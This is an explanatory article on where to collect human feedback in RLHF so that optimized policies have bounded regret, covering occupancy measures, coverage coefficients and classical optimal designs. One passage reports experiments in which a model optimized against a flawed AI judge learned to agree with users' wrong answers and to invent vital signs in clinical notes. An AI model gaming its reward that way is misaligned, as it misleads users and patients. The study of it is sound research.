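# Choosing where to collect human feedback so that optimized policies have bounded regret

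## What is being chosen, and what does regret measure?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains AI systems for tasks where nobody can write an exact formula for good behaviour. People judge samples of the system's behaviour, a reward model uses their judgments to predict a numerical score for how good any behaviour is, and an optimizer searches for behaviour with a high predicted score, or reward. The method is best known for its use in chatbots, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) also covers its use in robotics, image generation and games.

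People can judge only a small part of what a system might do, so someone has to choose which samples to show them. This is an experimental design problem, with a pool of candidate questions and a limit on how many can be answered. A good choice of questions lets the optimizer reach behaviour close to the best available using only the learned reward.

### States, actions and occupancy

The usual setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the system is in a state s, takes an action a, earns a reward r(s,a), and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. The pair (s,a) is called a state-action pair. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of taking each action a in each state s.

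For language models, the statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) treats the prompt as the state and the whole response as the action, which makes a state-action pair a prompt with one response. Many methods also treat prompts as independent of one another, so the process ends after a single action. This simplification is called a contextual bandit.

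Judging a policy means adding up rewards over time, which is awkward because each action affects which states come later. The occupancy measure gets around this by recording how often a policy visits each pair. The discounted version, as *TRAM* (2024) states it, is

μ_π(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t · Pr(the policy is in s and takes a at step t),

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later visits count for less, and the factor (1 − γ) makes all the entries add up to one. With γ = 0.9, a pair that the policy visits only at the first step has occupancy 0.1, and a pair that it visits only at the second step has 0.09. For tasks with a fixed number of steps there is an undiscounted version, which *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (2024) defines as the expected number of visits in an episode. In the one-step language-model case the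 occupancy of a pair is simply the probability of the prompt times the probability of the response.

The value of a policy is then an inner product, a sum over pairs of occupancy times reward:

V(π) = Σ μ_π(s,a) · r(s,a) = ⟨μ_π, r⟩.

Dividing this number by the constant 1 − γ gives the expected discounted total reward and doesn't change how policies rank. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recovers the policy from its occupancy by dividing the entry for each state-action pair by the total for its state, so describing a policy by its occupancy loses no information. Because the value is an inner product, an error in the estimated reward of one pair distorts a policy's estimated value in proportion to how often the policy visits that pair.

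### From queries to a policy

The process has four steps: a team chooses queries, people label them, a program fits a reward model to the labels, and an optimizer looks for a policy that does well under the fitted reward. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a language-model version in which the original model first generates a large pool of responses and the team selects a smaller set of pairs for labelling. Its final step includes a penalty that keeps the new policy close to the original model. Some pipelines merge the last two steps and train the policy directly on the labels, and others repeat the whole process several times. In every variant, human judgment enters only through the labels. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that the reward model is trained to predict people's answers but then used to find a policy, and a model fitted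 for the first purpose may serve the second badly.

A label can rate a single state-action pair, either with a score, say from 1 to 5, or with a thumbs up or down. It can also be a comparison, in which a person sees two responses to the same prompt, or two trajectories (sequences of states and actions), and says which is better. Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes comparisons as the common choice for language models. Some teams offer an eight-point scale, from strong preference for one response to strong preference for the other, but still reduce the answer to a binary choice before training. A main reason for using comparisons is that people find it hard to assign numbers consistently. To infer rewards from comparisons, theorists usually assume that the probability of preferring one item is a logistic function of the reward difference.

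Most of the theory also assumes that the reward is linear. Each pair has a known feature vector φ(s,a) of d numbers, and the reward is r(s,a) = ⟨θ, φ(s,a)⟩ for some unknown weight vector θ. Fitting the reward model means estimating θ. For a language model, the features can come from the network's internal representation of the prompt and response, and Liu and colleagues list d = 768 for the small version of GPT-2 and 4,096 for LLaMA 7B. Under this assumption, a label on one pair carries information about every pair with overlapping features, so a few thousand labels can help estimate the rewards of millions of responses. If the features instead give each pair its own coordinate, a label on one pair gives no information about any other.

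A policy's value is also linear in θ. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write it as ⟨θ, φ(π)⟩, where φ(π) is the expected discounted sum of feature vectors along the policy's path. The analysis therefore depends on a policy only through this vector, which has length d. In practice, teams usually train the entire network, including the features, on the comparisons, so the linear model is a simplification.

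### The regret of the final policy

Regret is the true value of the best policy minus the true value of the policy chosen:

Regret(π̂) = max_π V(π) − V(π̂).

Both values use the true reward. The learned reward affects regret only by determining which policy π̂ the optimizer returns.

In a simple example, there is one state and three actions, A, B and C, with true rewards 1, 0.9 and 0. The process ends after one action, so a policy's occupancy measure is just its three action probabilities. Choosing A gives regret 0, choosing B gives 0.1 and choosing C gives 1, so a policy π that mixes them has regret 0.1·π(B) + π(C). If the tolerance is 0.2, always choosing B is acceptable, but always choosing C is a high-regret policy. Under a stricter goal, best-arm identification, B and C are equally failures because neither is the best action.

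With many states, regret also depends on how the loss is combined across them. Brunskill, Karmarkar and Li (2026), in *Active Learning for Stochastic Contextual Linear Bandits*, average the loss over the contexts the policy will meet in use. Scheid and colleagues take the loss on the worst prompt in the pool. A policy that fails badly on one very rare prompt can have a small average loss but a large worst-case loss, so two theorems that both bound "regret" may give quite different guarantees.

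Much of the literature on learning by trial and error uses "regret" to mean cumulative regret, the sum of the losses from every action tried during learning. If a team collects 300 labels in the example, 100 on each action, the cumulative regret is 100 × 0.1 + 100 × 1 = 110. The final policy still has zero regret if the labels are good enough to put A first.

*Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) uses the term simple regret for the loss of the final recommendation, and illustrates how it differs from cumulative regret with two kinds of trial. In a trial of treatments for a severe disease, each patient who gets the wrong treatment is a real loss, so cumulative regret is the right measure. A cosmetics company testing several formulas for a cream cares only about the one it ends up selling. Labelling is mostly like the cosmetics case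 because, as Scheid and colleagues remark, asking someone to rate two bad responses harms nobody. The analogy weakens when a company gathers feedback from live users, since a poor response then goes to someone who wanted a good one.

Bubeck and colleagues proved that minimizing cumulative regret conflicts with minimizing final regret. Low cumulative regret does help to a degree, since recommending one of the past actions at random gives an expected final regret equal to the average loss per round. But if an algorithm's expected cumulative regret after n rounds grows no faster than some function ε(n), then on some problems its expected final regret is at least (Δ/2)·exp(−D·ε(n)), where Δ is the gap between the best action and the next best and D is a constant. The best achievable ε(n) is of order log n, so final regret on those problems shrinks no faster than a power of n, whereas trying every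 action equally often makes it shrink exponentially. This happens because an algorithm with low cumulative regret samples poor actions so seldom that it is slow to correct errors in its estimates of them. The result applies to large n. For small and moderate budgets, Bubeck and colleagues found that algorithms built for low cumulative regret can beat equal sampling.

When the learner may also choose the contexts, cumulative regret no longer makes sense as a goal. Brunskill and colleagues imagine a learner that picks the same context every round. It soon finds a good action there and adds almost no further regret, but it learns nothing about how to act in other contexts.

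Regret also differs from the reward model's average error, the usual measure of how well a model fits its data. Average squared error changes smoothly as predictions change, while regret can jump. Suppose the model correctly predicts 1 for A, and its prediction for B rises from 0.99 to 1.01. The error barely changes, but the optimizer switches from A to B and regret goes from 0 to 0.1. A prediction of −5 for C, by contrast, is a very large error that adds no regret, because the optimizer avoids C anyway. A low average error also doesn't rule out a policy that chooses C. Brunskill and colleagues stress that, because of this discontinuity, older results on active learning for regression can't be applied directly, since they rely on a smooth loss.

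### Scarce labels, fixed designs and adaptive queries

All of this matters more because labels cost money. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) puts a human comparison at about $1.30, counting only the annotator's pay, and a helpfulness comparison that AI models generate and label at roughly one cent. Specialists cost far more. Recruiters now advertise up to $400 an hour for attorneys who teach and grade models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). At that rate, a comparison that takes ten minutes costs about $67.

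A pool of 10,000 prompts with 20 responses each, well within the usual range that Scheid and colleagues give, contains 1.9 million candidate comparisons between responses to the same prompt. Labelling each comparison once at $1.30 would cost about $2.5 million, and one label per comparison is often too few. When Banerjee and colleagues had two members of their team judge the same 50 pairs of summaries, the two agreed on only 60%.

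AI labels are the obvious alternative to human feedback, and they work well on a small budget. Banerjee and colleagues trained three open models separately on human-labelled and AI-labelled data, and found that the AI-labelled data did at least as well at every matched budget up to $1,000. On helpfulness, human data overtook it for two of the three models, but only at $13,000. On summarization, human data never caught up. The gains from AI labels mostly levelled off within a few hundred dollars, which the researchers attribute to the quality of the data, so buying more labels of the same kind would probably not have helped. Where human judgment is itself the standard, labels remain scarce and it still matters where they are collected.

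A design describes that placement as a distribution over the candidate queries, giving the share of the labels each receives. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) draw comparisons at random from such a distribution and judge the design by the value of the resulting policy. In the three-action example, a design is three numbers that add up to one, such as a third each.

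A fixed design sets the shares before the first answer arrives. Adaptive querying revises them as answers come in. If thirty labels have already shown C to be poor, for example, the rest can go to telling A from B. This uses information that a fixed design ignores, but annotators have to wait for the algorithm between answers. Scheid and colleagues consider it impractical to collect each answer before choosing the next pair, and Han and colleagues note that annotation is easier to organize when the comparisons are ready in advance. Actual contracts fall in between. Lambert describes a typical one as lasting about six weeks, with data arriving in weekly batches and a price of around $500,000 at the smaller end. A team on that schedule can change its design between batches, which allows a handful of revisions.

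## Which policies do the labels have to cover?

A bad policy does harm only if the learned reward ranks it at least as high as the best policy. How large an error in the learned reward this requires depends on how bad the policy is and which states it visits. The choice of where to collect labels determines whether an error that large can remain after labelling.

### The exclusion inequality

Let r be the true reward, r̂ the learned reward and e = r̂ − r the error. Let π* be the best policy and π some other policy with regret R. Since value is occupancy times reward,

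R = ⟨μ_π* − μ_π, r⟩.

An optimizer that maximizes learned value returns π only if π scores at least as well as π* under r̂:

⟨μ_π − μ_π*, r̂⟩ ≥ 0.

Replacing r̂ with r + e turns the left side into −R plus a term in the error, so the condition becomes

⟨μ_π − μ_π*, e⟩ ≥ R.

The errors, weighted by the difference between the two policies' occupancies, have to add up to at least R. Overrating pairs that π visits more often favors π, as does underrating pairs that π* visits more often. Errors cancel on pairs that both policies visit equally often.

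To bring in the design, write ρ(s,a) for the share of labels that the pair (s,a) receives. The mean squared error under the design is MSE = Σ ρ(s,a)·e(s,a)². Now divide each occupancy difference by √ρ and multiply the matching error by √ρ, which leaves the sum unchanged. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which bounds an inner product by the product of the two vectors' lengths, then gives

⟨μ_π − μ_π*, e⟩ ≤ √K · √MSE, where K = Σ (μ_π(s,a) − μ_π*(s,a))² / ρ(s,a).

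If π wins, R can be no larger than √(K · MSE). So π cannot win whenever

R² > K · MSE.

K is large when the design puts little weight on the pairs where the two policies differ, so a large K means poor coverage. The mean squared error is relative to the true reward, not the noisy labels, so nobody observes it directly. It shrinks as labels accumulate. If the optimizer may stop short of the maximum by η, the same argument holds with R − η in place of R.

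The mean squared error is a single number that applies to all policies. If the inequality holds for every policy whose regret exceeds the tolerance, the optimizer must return a policy within the tolerance. Checking deterministic policies is enough, because a mixture can rank first only if every policy in it does.

The condition is equivalent to K < R²/MSE. For a given error, a policy with regret 1 can have a K one hundred times larger than a policy with regret 0.1 and still lose, so the worst policies need the least coverage. The requirement becomes stricter as regret falls towards the tolerance. It disappears below the tolerance because those policies are allowed to win.

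The policies that are hard to exclude visit quite different pairs from the best policy and lose only a little more than the tolerance by doing so. Low regret alone isn't enough. For example, a policy that follows π* with probability 0.99 and π with probability 0.01 has 1/100 of π's regret and 1/10,000 of its K, so R²/K is the same for both.

### The three actions again

In the earlier example, the true rewards of A, B and C are 1, 0.9 and 0, and the tolerance is 0.2. Suppose a team thinks C is obviously bad and gives it 1% of the labels, splitting the rest equally between A and B. For the policy that always chooses C, the occupancy difference is 1 on C and −1 on A, so K = 1/0.01 + 1/0.495 ≈ 102. The regret is 1, and the inequality rules out C only when the mean squared error is below 1/102, or about 0.0098. With equal weights, K = 3 + 3 = 6, so an error below 0.167 is enough.

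| Share of labels for A, B, C | K for C | Error that rules out C | K for B | Error that rules out B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.495, 0.495, 0.01 | 102 | below 0.0098 | 4.04 | below 0.0025 |
| 1/3 each | 6 | below 0.167 | 6 | below 0.0017 |

The threshold of 0.0098 is exact. Suppose the reward model predicts 0.98 for A, 0.9 for B and 0.98 for C, so that C ties with A for first place. The prediction for A is nearly right and the prediction for B is exactly right. The error on C is large but has only 1% of the weight in the average, so the mean squared error is 0.0098.

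The two rows measure error under different designs, but their thresholds are comparable if each label equals the true reward plus noise of variance σ² and the model predicts the average label for each action. With n labels in all, an action with share ρ has an expected squared error of σ²/(nρ). Weighting this by ρ gives σ²/n, so the total for the three actions is 3σ²/n under either design. With σ² = 1, the expected error falls below the threshold for C after about 306 labels with the lopsided design, only three of which go to C, and after 18 with equal weights.

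The right design depends on the tolerance. If the team instead insisted on finding A, it would also have to rule out B, and the lopsided design would need fewer labels, about 1,210 rather than 1,800.

The example also shows why K uses the difference between two occupancies. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, use the same Cauchy-Schwarz step to bound the error in one policy's value by √(Σ μ_π²/ρ) · √MSE. Bounding regret this way requires adding two such terms, one for each policy, which loses the cancellation between them. For a policy that chooses A 99% of the time and C 1% of the time, with equal weights, the two separate bounds rule it out only when the error is below about 0.0000084, while the bound on the difference rules it out when the error is below 0.167. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for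 Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) draws the same distinction between two ways of training against a worst-case reward. The guarantee for the method that protects a policy's value depends on how well the data cover that policy, while the guarantee for the one that limits its regret depends on coverage relative to plausible competitors.

### When the labels miss a bad policy

If a pair has no labels and the two policies visit it at different rates, K is infinite and the inequality excludes nothing. The labels themselves, and not just the bound, then fail to rule out a reward that ranks π above π*. Suppose π spends a share p of its time on unlabelled pairs and π* spends a smaller share q. Add a bonus c to the true reward on every unlabelled pair. The new reward still fits noiseless labels perfectly, because it differs from the true reward only on pairs without labels. But it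 changes the gap between the two policies from −R to −R + c(p − q), so π scores higher than π* once c exceeds R/(p − q). If π* visits unlabelled pairs more often, a penalty on those pairs has the same effect.

In a one-step problem, a large enough bonus on C alone makes C the optimal action. With many steps, a very large bonus makes the optimizer choose the policy that visits the unlabelled pairs most, which may be worse than π or may be harmless.

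The argument assumes that the class of possible reward models includes the true reward with the bonus added. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, adding the bonus may push the reward outside that range. If the reward is linear and C's feature vector is a weighted sum of those of A and B, exact labels on A and B determine the reward of C. If each pair has its own coordinate, labels on some pairs don't restrict the rewards of others, so they don't rule out the bonus. G-optimal design, the subject of the next section, uses the linear relationship between rewards to cover many pairs with few labels.

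Something close to this failure happens when teams label ordinary samples of a language model's output. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) studies a cheap AI judge that a team corrects with a small number of true labels before optimizing against it. In the paper's simplified model, one good output has true reward 0 and m bad outputs each have true reward −1. The judge gives the good output a score of 0 and each bad output a score of γ > 0. The original language model produces a bad output with probability ε.

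With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.5, the judge's mean squared error on ordinary samples is only 0.0225. The policy that samples evenly from the bad outputs has regret 1 and a K of about 101, so excluding it would require an error below 0.0099, and strong optimization does end up on the bad outputs. If each label corrects the judge only on the output that received it, preventing this by sampling from the original model takes on the order of (m/ε)·log m labels. Any method of choosing outputs at random needs at least about m·log m labels, so ordinary sampling uses roughly 1/ε times as many as necessary.

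They then tested this on a language model that answered trivia questions after a user had stated a wrong answer. The model initially gave the wrong answer 3.1% of the time, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. Optimizing against the uncorrected judge raised the error rate to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on the model's ordinary answers still left the error rate above 33%, because 97% of those labels fell on correct answers.

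### Choosing a design before knowing the answer

A team cannot use the inequality directly to decide where to collect labels. K depends on the best policy's occupancy, and the requirement applies only to policies whose regret exceeds the tolerance. Before collecting labels, nobody knows that occupancy or which policies have regret that high.

A team that knew A was best and C was the only unacceptable action could give half the labels to each and none to B, because choosing B by mistake gives a regret of only 0.1. K for C would then be 4, and with σ² = 1 about 8 labels would be enough, compared with 18 under equal weights. But if the team confused B with C, C would get no labels, and the reward model could give it any score.

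Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the coverage coefficients in much of the existing theory's error bounds depend on the unknown optimal parameters, so a team can neither compute them nor use them to choose data. They replace the optimal parameters with the current estimate and update it as labels arrive.

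Adaptive querying is one way to avoid this circularity. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) shows that two rounds of labeling can be enough. The method first collects labels on responses from the original model, called the reference policy, then fits a reward model and optimizes a policy against it. It then collects labels on responses from the resulting policy and refits the reward model on all the data.

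Their objective includes a KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and a larger η means a weaker penalty. Up to constants and logarithms, the method needs η²D² labels in the first round and η/ε in the second to bring regret on this objective down to ε. D is larger when the reference policy poorly covers the differences between possible reward functions. Poor coverage therefore increases the number of labels needed in the first round, but it doesn't multiply the η/ε term. D must still be finite, so this kind of adaptation cannot make up for a first round that misses a region entirely. Later methods choose queries by how much each could reduce regret.

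The other option is to cover every policy in advance, so that it doesn't matter which policy is best or which ones are bad.

### A design that covers every policy

For a design ρ, let the worst density ratio C(ρ) be the largest value of μ_π(s,a)/ρ(s,a) over all policies π and all pairs (s,a). If C(ρ) = 10, no policy visits any pair more than ten times as often as the design labels it.

A bound on this ratio also bounds K. For non-negative numbers, (a − b)² is at most a² + b², so K is at most Σ μ_π²/ρ + Σ μ_π*²/ρ. Each of these sums is at most C(ρ), because μ/ρ never exceeds C(ρ) and an occupancy measure sums to one. So K ≤ 2C(ρ) for every policy, whichever policy is best. The design therefore excludes all policies with regret above ε once the mean squared error is below ε²/(2C(ρ)).

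In a finite problem with known dynamics, let u(s,a) be the largest occupancy that any policy achieves on the pair (s,a), and let U be the sum of u(s,a) over all pairs. The design that minimizes C(ρ) gives each pair the weight u(s,a)/U, and its worst ratio is U.

Under this design, the ratio for any policy and pair is U · μ_π(s,a)/u(s,a), which is at most U because no policy's occupancy exceeds u(s,a). For each pair, some policy reaches occupancy u(s,a), so any design ρ must satisfy u(s,a) ≤ C(ρ) · ρ(s,a). Summing over pairs gives U ≤ C(ρ), because a design's weights add up to one. No design can therefore have a worst ratio below U. The optimum is also unique, because any other design gives some reachable pair less than u(s,a)/U, and the ratio on that pair then exceeds U.

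Computing u(s,a) requires solving one planning problem for each state-action pair. The reward is 1 on that pair and 0 everywhere else, so a policy's value equals its occupancy of the pair, and the best achievable value is u(s,a). A problem with 1,000 states and 10 actions needs 10,000 planning runs but no human labels.

A small two-step problem shows how this differs from labelling every pair equally. In the starting state, the action "left" always leads to state L, while "right" leads to state R with probability 0.1 and otherwise to L. L and R each offer two actions, and the episode ends after one is taken. If each step counts as half of the total, a policy can reach an occupancy of 0.5 on either starting action and on either action in L, but at most 0.05 on either action in R. So U = 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.05 = 2.1. The covering design gives about 24% of the labels to each of the first four pairs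 and 2.4% to each pair in R. Its worst ratio is 2.1, compared with 3 for equal weights of 1/6.

With a tolerance of 0.2 in average reward per step, noise of variance 1 and a separate estimate for each pair, the bound requires about 630 labels with the covering design and 900 with equal weights. The covering design puts fewer labels on pairs that policies rarely reach, because those labels do less to prevent regret. It minimizes an upper bound on K rather than K itself, so a design tailored to the policies that matter can still achieve a lower K.

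Xie, Foster and colleagues proved this result in a different setting in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They call the worst ratio for a given data distribution its concentrability. The coverability of the environment is the smallest concentrability that any distribution can achieve, and they show that it equals the sum of the largest achievable occupancies. They treat each time step separately and take the largest sum, but the argument is the same.

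Their learner doesn't know the dynamics and never computes the best distribution. It explores by trial and error and observes rewards for free. Even so, they prove that its cumulative regret over T episodes grows roughly as the square root of the product of coverability and T, provided its class of value functions satisfies a strong condition called completeness. In labelling, by contrast, each reward costs money, while planning needs no annotators.

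Coverability is never larger than the number of state-action pairs and can be much smaller. A video game may have an enormous number of possible screen images but only a few hidden states that determine what happens. Xie and colleagues show that coverability is then at most the number of hidden states times the number of actions, so a game with 10 hidden states and 4 actions has coverability of at most 40, however many images it can display. They also show that this bound holds after adding background noise the player cannot influence.

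Low coverability alone doesn't keep the number of labels small. If the reward model estimates every image separately, its mean squared error still grows with the number of images. The model must also be drawn from a restricted class of reward functions, so that labels on one image inform predictions on others. For a finite class containing the true reward, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) prove an error bound in *Pointwise or Pairwise* that grows with the logarithm of the number of functions and is inversely proportional to the number of independently drawn contexts. With one label per context, a covering design then needs a number of labels proportional to coverability times that logarithm, divided by ε².

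### Coverage conditions for language models

In the one-step language-model setting, an unrestricted policy can give any response probability one. The largest achievable occupancy of a prompt-response pair is then the probability of its prompt, so the covering design labels all responses to a prompt equally often, and coverability U equals the number of responses. This works for a pool of 20 responses per prompt, where U = 20, but U is far too large to be useful when the responses are all possible texts.

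Sampling from the reference policy doesn't solve the problem. Global coverage, the strongest condition that Zhao and colleagues consider, limits how many times more likely a response can be under any policy than under the reference policy. If a response has 100 tokens and the reference policy gives each one probability 0.5, the response has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so a policy that always produces it makes it about 10³⁰ times more likely.

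The standard argument also makes the regret bound depend on this ratio more strongly than necessary. According to Zhao and colleagues, earlier analyses bound regret by 2C·√MSE, where C is the global coverage coefficient, while the calculation above gives √(2C · MSE). If C = 100 and the error shrinks in proportion to the number of labels, the second bound guarantees the same regret with 200 times fewer labels, but neither bound is useful when C is near 10³⁰.

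Theorists therefore try to cover fewer policies. One approach is to cover only policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy, since the KL penalty keeps the optimized policy close to it. In *The Importance of Online Data* (2024), optimizing a learned reward under a KL penalty requires only this local coverage, but the regret bound for direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on the labels without a separate reward model, requires global coverage.

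Local coverage can still be very demanding. Suppose a policy raises one response from probability 10⁻³⁰ to 0.01 and scales the others down. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is only about 0.63, but the density ratio on that response is 10²⁸. The paper conjectures that covering the best policy alone isn't enough for this kind of training, because a KL penalty allows large increases in the probability of rare responses.

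A better limit comes from the form of the policies the penalized optimizer can return. With an exact optimizer, the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times exp(η · reward). If rewards lie between −B and B, no response's probability can change by more than a factor of e^(2ηB). *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) gives the same bound. The factor is about 55 when ηB = 2 and about 5 × 10⁸ when ηB = 10. Ordinary samples therefore give adequate coverage when the optimizer makes small changes, but coverage quickly becomes inadequate as the penalty weakens.

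Lee and colleagues use the reward class to narrow the set of responses that the labels must cover. Their all-policy coefficient counts a response only if some reward function in the class could make it the best response to the prompt. In the three-action example with 1% of labels on C, the coefficient is 100 if the class allows C to be best and about 2 if prior knowledge rules that out. An optimizer that simply maximizes the learned reward needs this all-policy coverage. A pessimistic optimizer, which lowers its reward estimates for uncertain responses, needs coverage only of the best policy because it no longer chooses overrated responses with few labels.

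The remaining option is to compute a covering design for the smaller set of policies. Dandapanthula and colleagues do this for the policies that an exact penalized optimizer could return if the reward lay within a chosen distance of the AI judge's scores. The best design, which they call the envelope, weights each output by the largest probability that any of these policies gives it. The proof is the two-step argument above.

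The envelope also has a closed form that depends only on the probabilities under the model optimized against the uncorrected judge. A team can sample from the envelope by drawing outputs from that model and discarding the more probable ones more often. For a penalty of strength 1/β, regret is provably at most (β/2) · C(ρ) times the variance of the remaining reward error under the design. The bound uses variance instead of mean squared error because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change any ranking.

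In the trivia experiment, 256 labels drawn from the envelope brought the error rate down to 2.1%, below the original model's 3.1%. Covering all 116 question-answer pairs took about 450 draws from the envelope, compared with more than 14,000 from the original model. In a second experiment, a model wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctor's visits, and the judge rewarded notes that recorded vital signs, even invented ones. The researchers used eight labelled notes to revise the judge's instructions. Three or more fabricated vital signs appeared in 19.8% of the optimized model's notes when those eight were ordinary samples, but in only 1.0% when they came from the envelope. The labels revealed the judge's error, but another language model stood in for the physicians, so the experiment doesn't show how well doctors would have done.

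The envelope's guarantee depends on both the true reward and the corrected one lying within the chosen distance of the judge. Dandapanthula and colleagues say a team usually cannot verify this. A small distance makes coverage easier but may leave out the true reward. As the distance grows, the design moves towards weighting every possible output equally.

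## How do classical optimal designs decide what to label?

A linear reward model has only d unknown weights, so labels on a few well-chosen pairs can determine the rewards of all the others. Statisticians worked out how to choose measurements for such models decades ago, and their designs apply directly when people score single responses.

### Prediction variance

Suppose a team collects n labels, and each label equals the true reward ⟨θ, x⟩ of the labelled feature vector x plus independent noise of variance σ². Least squares chooses the estimate θ̂ whose predictions have the smallest total squared distance from the labels. If the design gives x the share ρ(x), the design matrix is

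S = Σ ρ(x) · x xᵀ,

where x xᵀ is the d-by-d table of products of the entries of x. The predicted reward of any feature vector z then has variance

σ² · v(z) / n, where v(z) = zᵀ S⁻¹ z.

The number v(z) is the prediction variance of z. It is large when few labels go to vectors that point in a similar direction to z, and infinite when z lies partly outside the span of the labeled vectors. It depends on the features and the design but not on the annotators' answers, so a team can compute it before collecting any labels.

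A pool might contain 1,000 candidate responses, 990 with features (1,0) and 10 with features (0,1). The second feature might mark rare responses, such as those that recommend a drug dose. If every candidate gets the same number of labels, S has 0.99 and 0.01 on its diagonal, and the prediction variance is about 1 for the common group and 100 for the rare one. If each group gets half the labels, both variances are 2.

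The mean squared error doesn't show this difference because, as in the three-action example, its expected value is dσ²/n under every design (2σ²/n here). With uniform labelling, half of this error comes from the 1% of labels on the rare group. An optimizer that can choose a rare response is exposed to the rare group's variance of 100, not to the average.

### What each criterion protects

A team can't make every prediction variance small at once, so it needs a single number to minimize. Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Near-Optimal Discrete Optimization for Experimental Design*, list six such criteria, each named by a letter. The table shows the share of labels that each of five of these criteria would assign to the rare group. The last column repeats the calculation after a change of units turns the rare feature vector into (0, 0.1).

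| Criterion | What it minimizes | Share for the rare group | Share after the change of units |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Average variance of the estimated weights | 50% | 91% |
| D | Volume of the confidence region for θ | 50% | 50% |
| E | Variance in the worst direction of length one | 50% | 99% |
| G | Largest prediction variance of any candidate | 50% | 50% |
| V | Average prediction variance over the pool | 9% | 9% |

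The change of units doesn't alter any reward, because the true weight on the second feature becomes ten times larger. It still affects A- and E-optimality, because they measure error in the weights themselves, and a shorter feature vector makes its weight harder to estimate. E-optimality even counts error in directions where no candidate lies. These criteria suit a scientist who wants to know the weights, but regret depends only on predicted rewards.

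V-optimality concerns predicted rewards and would suit a team that wanted the best average accuracy over the pool. But it leaves the rare group with a variance of about 11, which an optimizer can exploit. G-optimality limits the error on whichever candidate the optimizer might pick. The D-optimal design in the table agrees with the G-optimal one, even though D-optimality minimizes the volume of a confidence region, which has no obvious bearing on the worst prediction.

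### The Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem

Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that the two always agree. For candidates whose feature vectors span all d dimensions, the following statements about a design are equivalent:

- it is G-optimal;
- it is D-optimal;
- its largest prediction variance is exactly d.

At least one such design labels no more than d(d+1)/2 different candidates.

The proof starts from an average. Weighted by the design itself, prediction variance always averages to d, because

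Σ ρ(x) · xᵀS⁻¹x = trace(S⁻¹ Σ ρ(x) x xᵀ) = trace(I) = d.

The largest value can't be below the average, so no design has a worst variance smaller than d.

The D-optimal design reaches this limit. Moving a small share of the labels to one candidate x and scaling down the rest changes the logarithm of the determinant of S at the rate v(x) − d. At the maximum, no such move can increase this logarithm, so v(x) is at most d for every candidate. Conversely, if no candidate's variance exceeds d, no small move raises the determinant. Because its logarithm is a concave function of the shares, no large move raises it either, so the design is D-optimal.

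The design needs to label at most d(d+1)/2 candidates, because the symmetric matrix S has only that many independent entries. If more candidates receive labels, the team can shift weight among them without changing S until one candidate's weight reaches zero.

Geometrically, the vectors z with zᵀS⁻¹z ≤ d form an ellipsoid centred at zero. Under the optimal design, this is the smallest ellipsoid by volume that is centred at zero and contains every candidate. The candidates that receive labels all lie on its surface.

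In the example, the ellipsoid is a circle of radius 1. Extra copies of (1,0) don't change the circle, so 990 copies get no more labels than 10 would. A new candidate at (0.6, 0.6) would fall inside the circle, with a variance of 1.44, and need no labels. A new candidate at (0,2) would fall outside and stretch the circle into an ellipse. It would get all the labels that had gone to the rare group. Its variance would again be 2, because a longer vector is harder to predict but a label on it also measures its direction more precisely, and the two effects cancel.

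The worst variance therefore stays at d for any number of candidates, even infinitely many. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux et al., 2026) uses this result in a model of local electricity markets, where a grid operator asks households which changes to their energy use they would prefer. The possible changes form a continuum, but the number of questions needed for a given accuracy depends on d, not on the size of the continuum.

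### How many labels

Let g be the largest prediction variance under a design. If the noise is normally distributed, or has tails at least as thin, then with probability 1 − δ every prediction is within e of the true reward once

n ≥ 2σ² · g · log(2k/δ) / e²,

where k is the number of distinct feature vectors. In the example k is only 2, because candidates with the same features get the same prediction. For unit noise, an error of 0.1 and a probability of 95%, the logarithm is log 80, or about 4.38.

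| Labelling rule | Share for the rare group | Worst variance | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal labels per candidate | 1% | 100 | 87,600 |
| V-optimal | 9% | 11 | 9,600 |
| G-optimal | 50% | 2 | 1,750 |

The formula's estimates are conservative. With exactly normal noise, a direct calculation gives about 38,400 labels for uniform labelling and 1,000 for the optimal design, so the optimal design reduces the number of labels by a factor of 38, not 50. If a team stopped uniform labelling after 1,750 labels, the rare group would have received 17 or 18 of them, and the standard error of its predicted reward would be 0.24.

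*Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example, in which only one of L questions provides any information about one of the features. Ignoring logarithms, the paper bounds the largest squared error by order dL/n under uniform sampling and order d²/n under the optimal design, so the second bound doesn't depend on the number of questions. It has d² where the formula above has d·log k, because it holds for all possible candidates, however many there are. The d² is smaller only when k is larger than roughly e^d.

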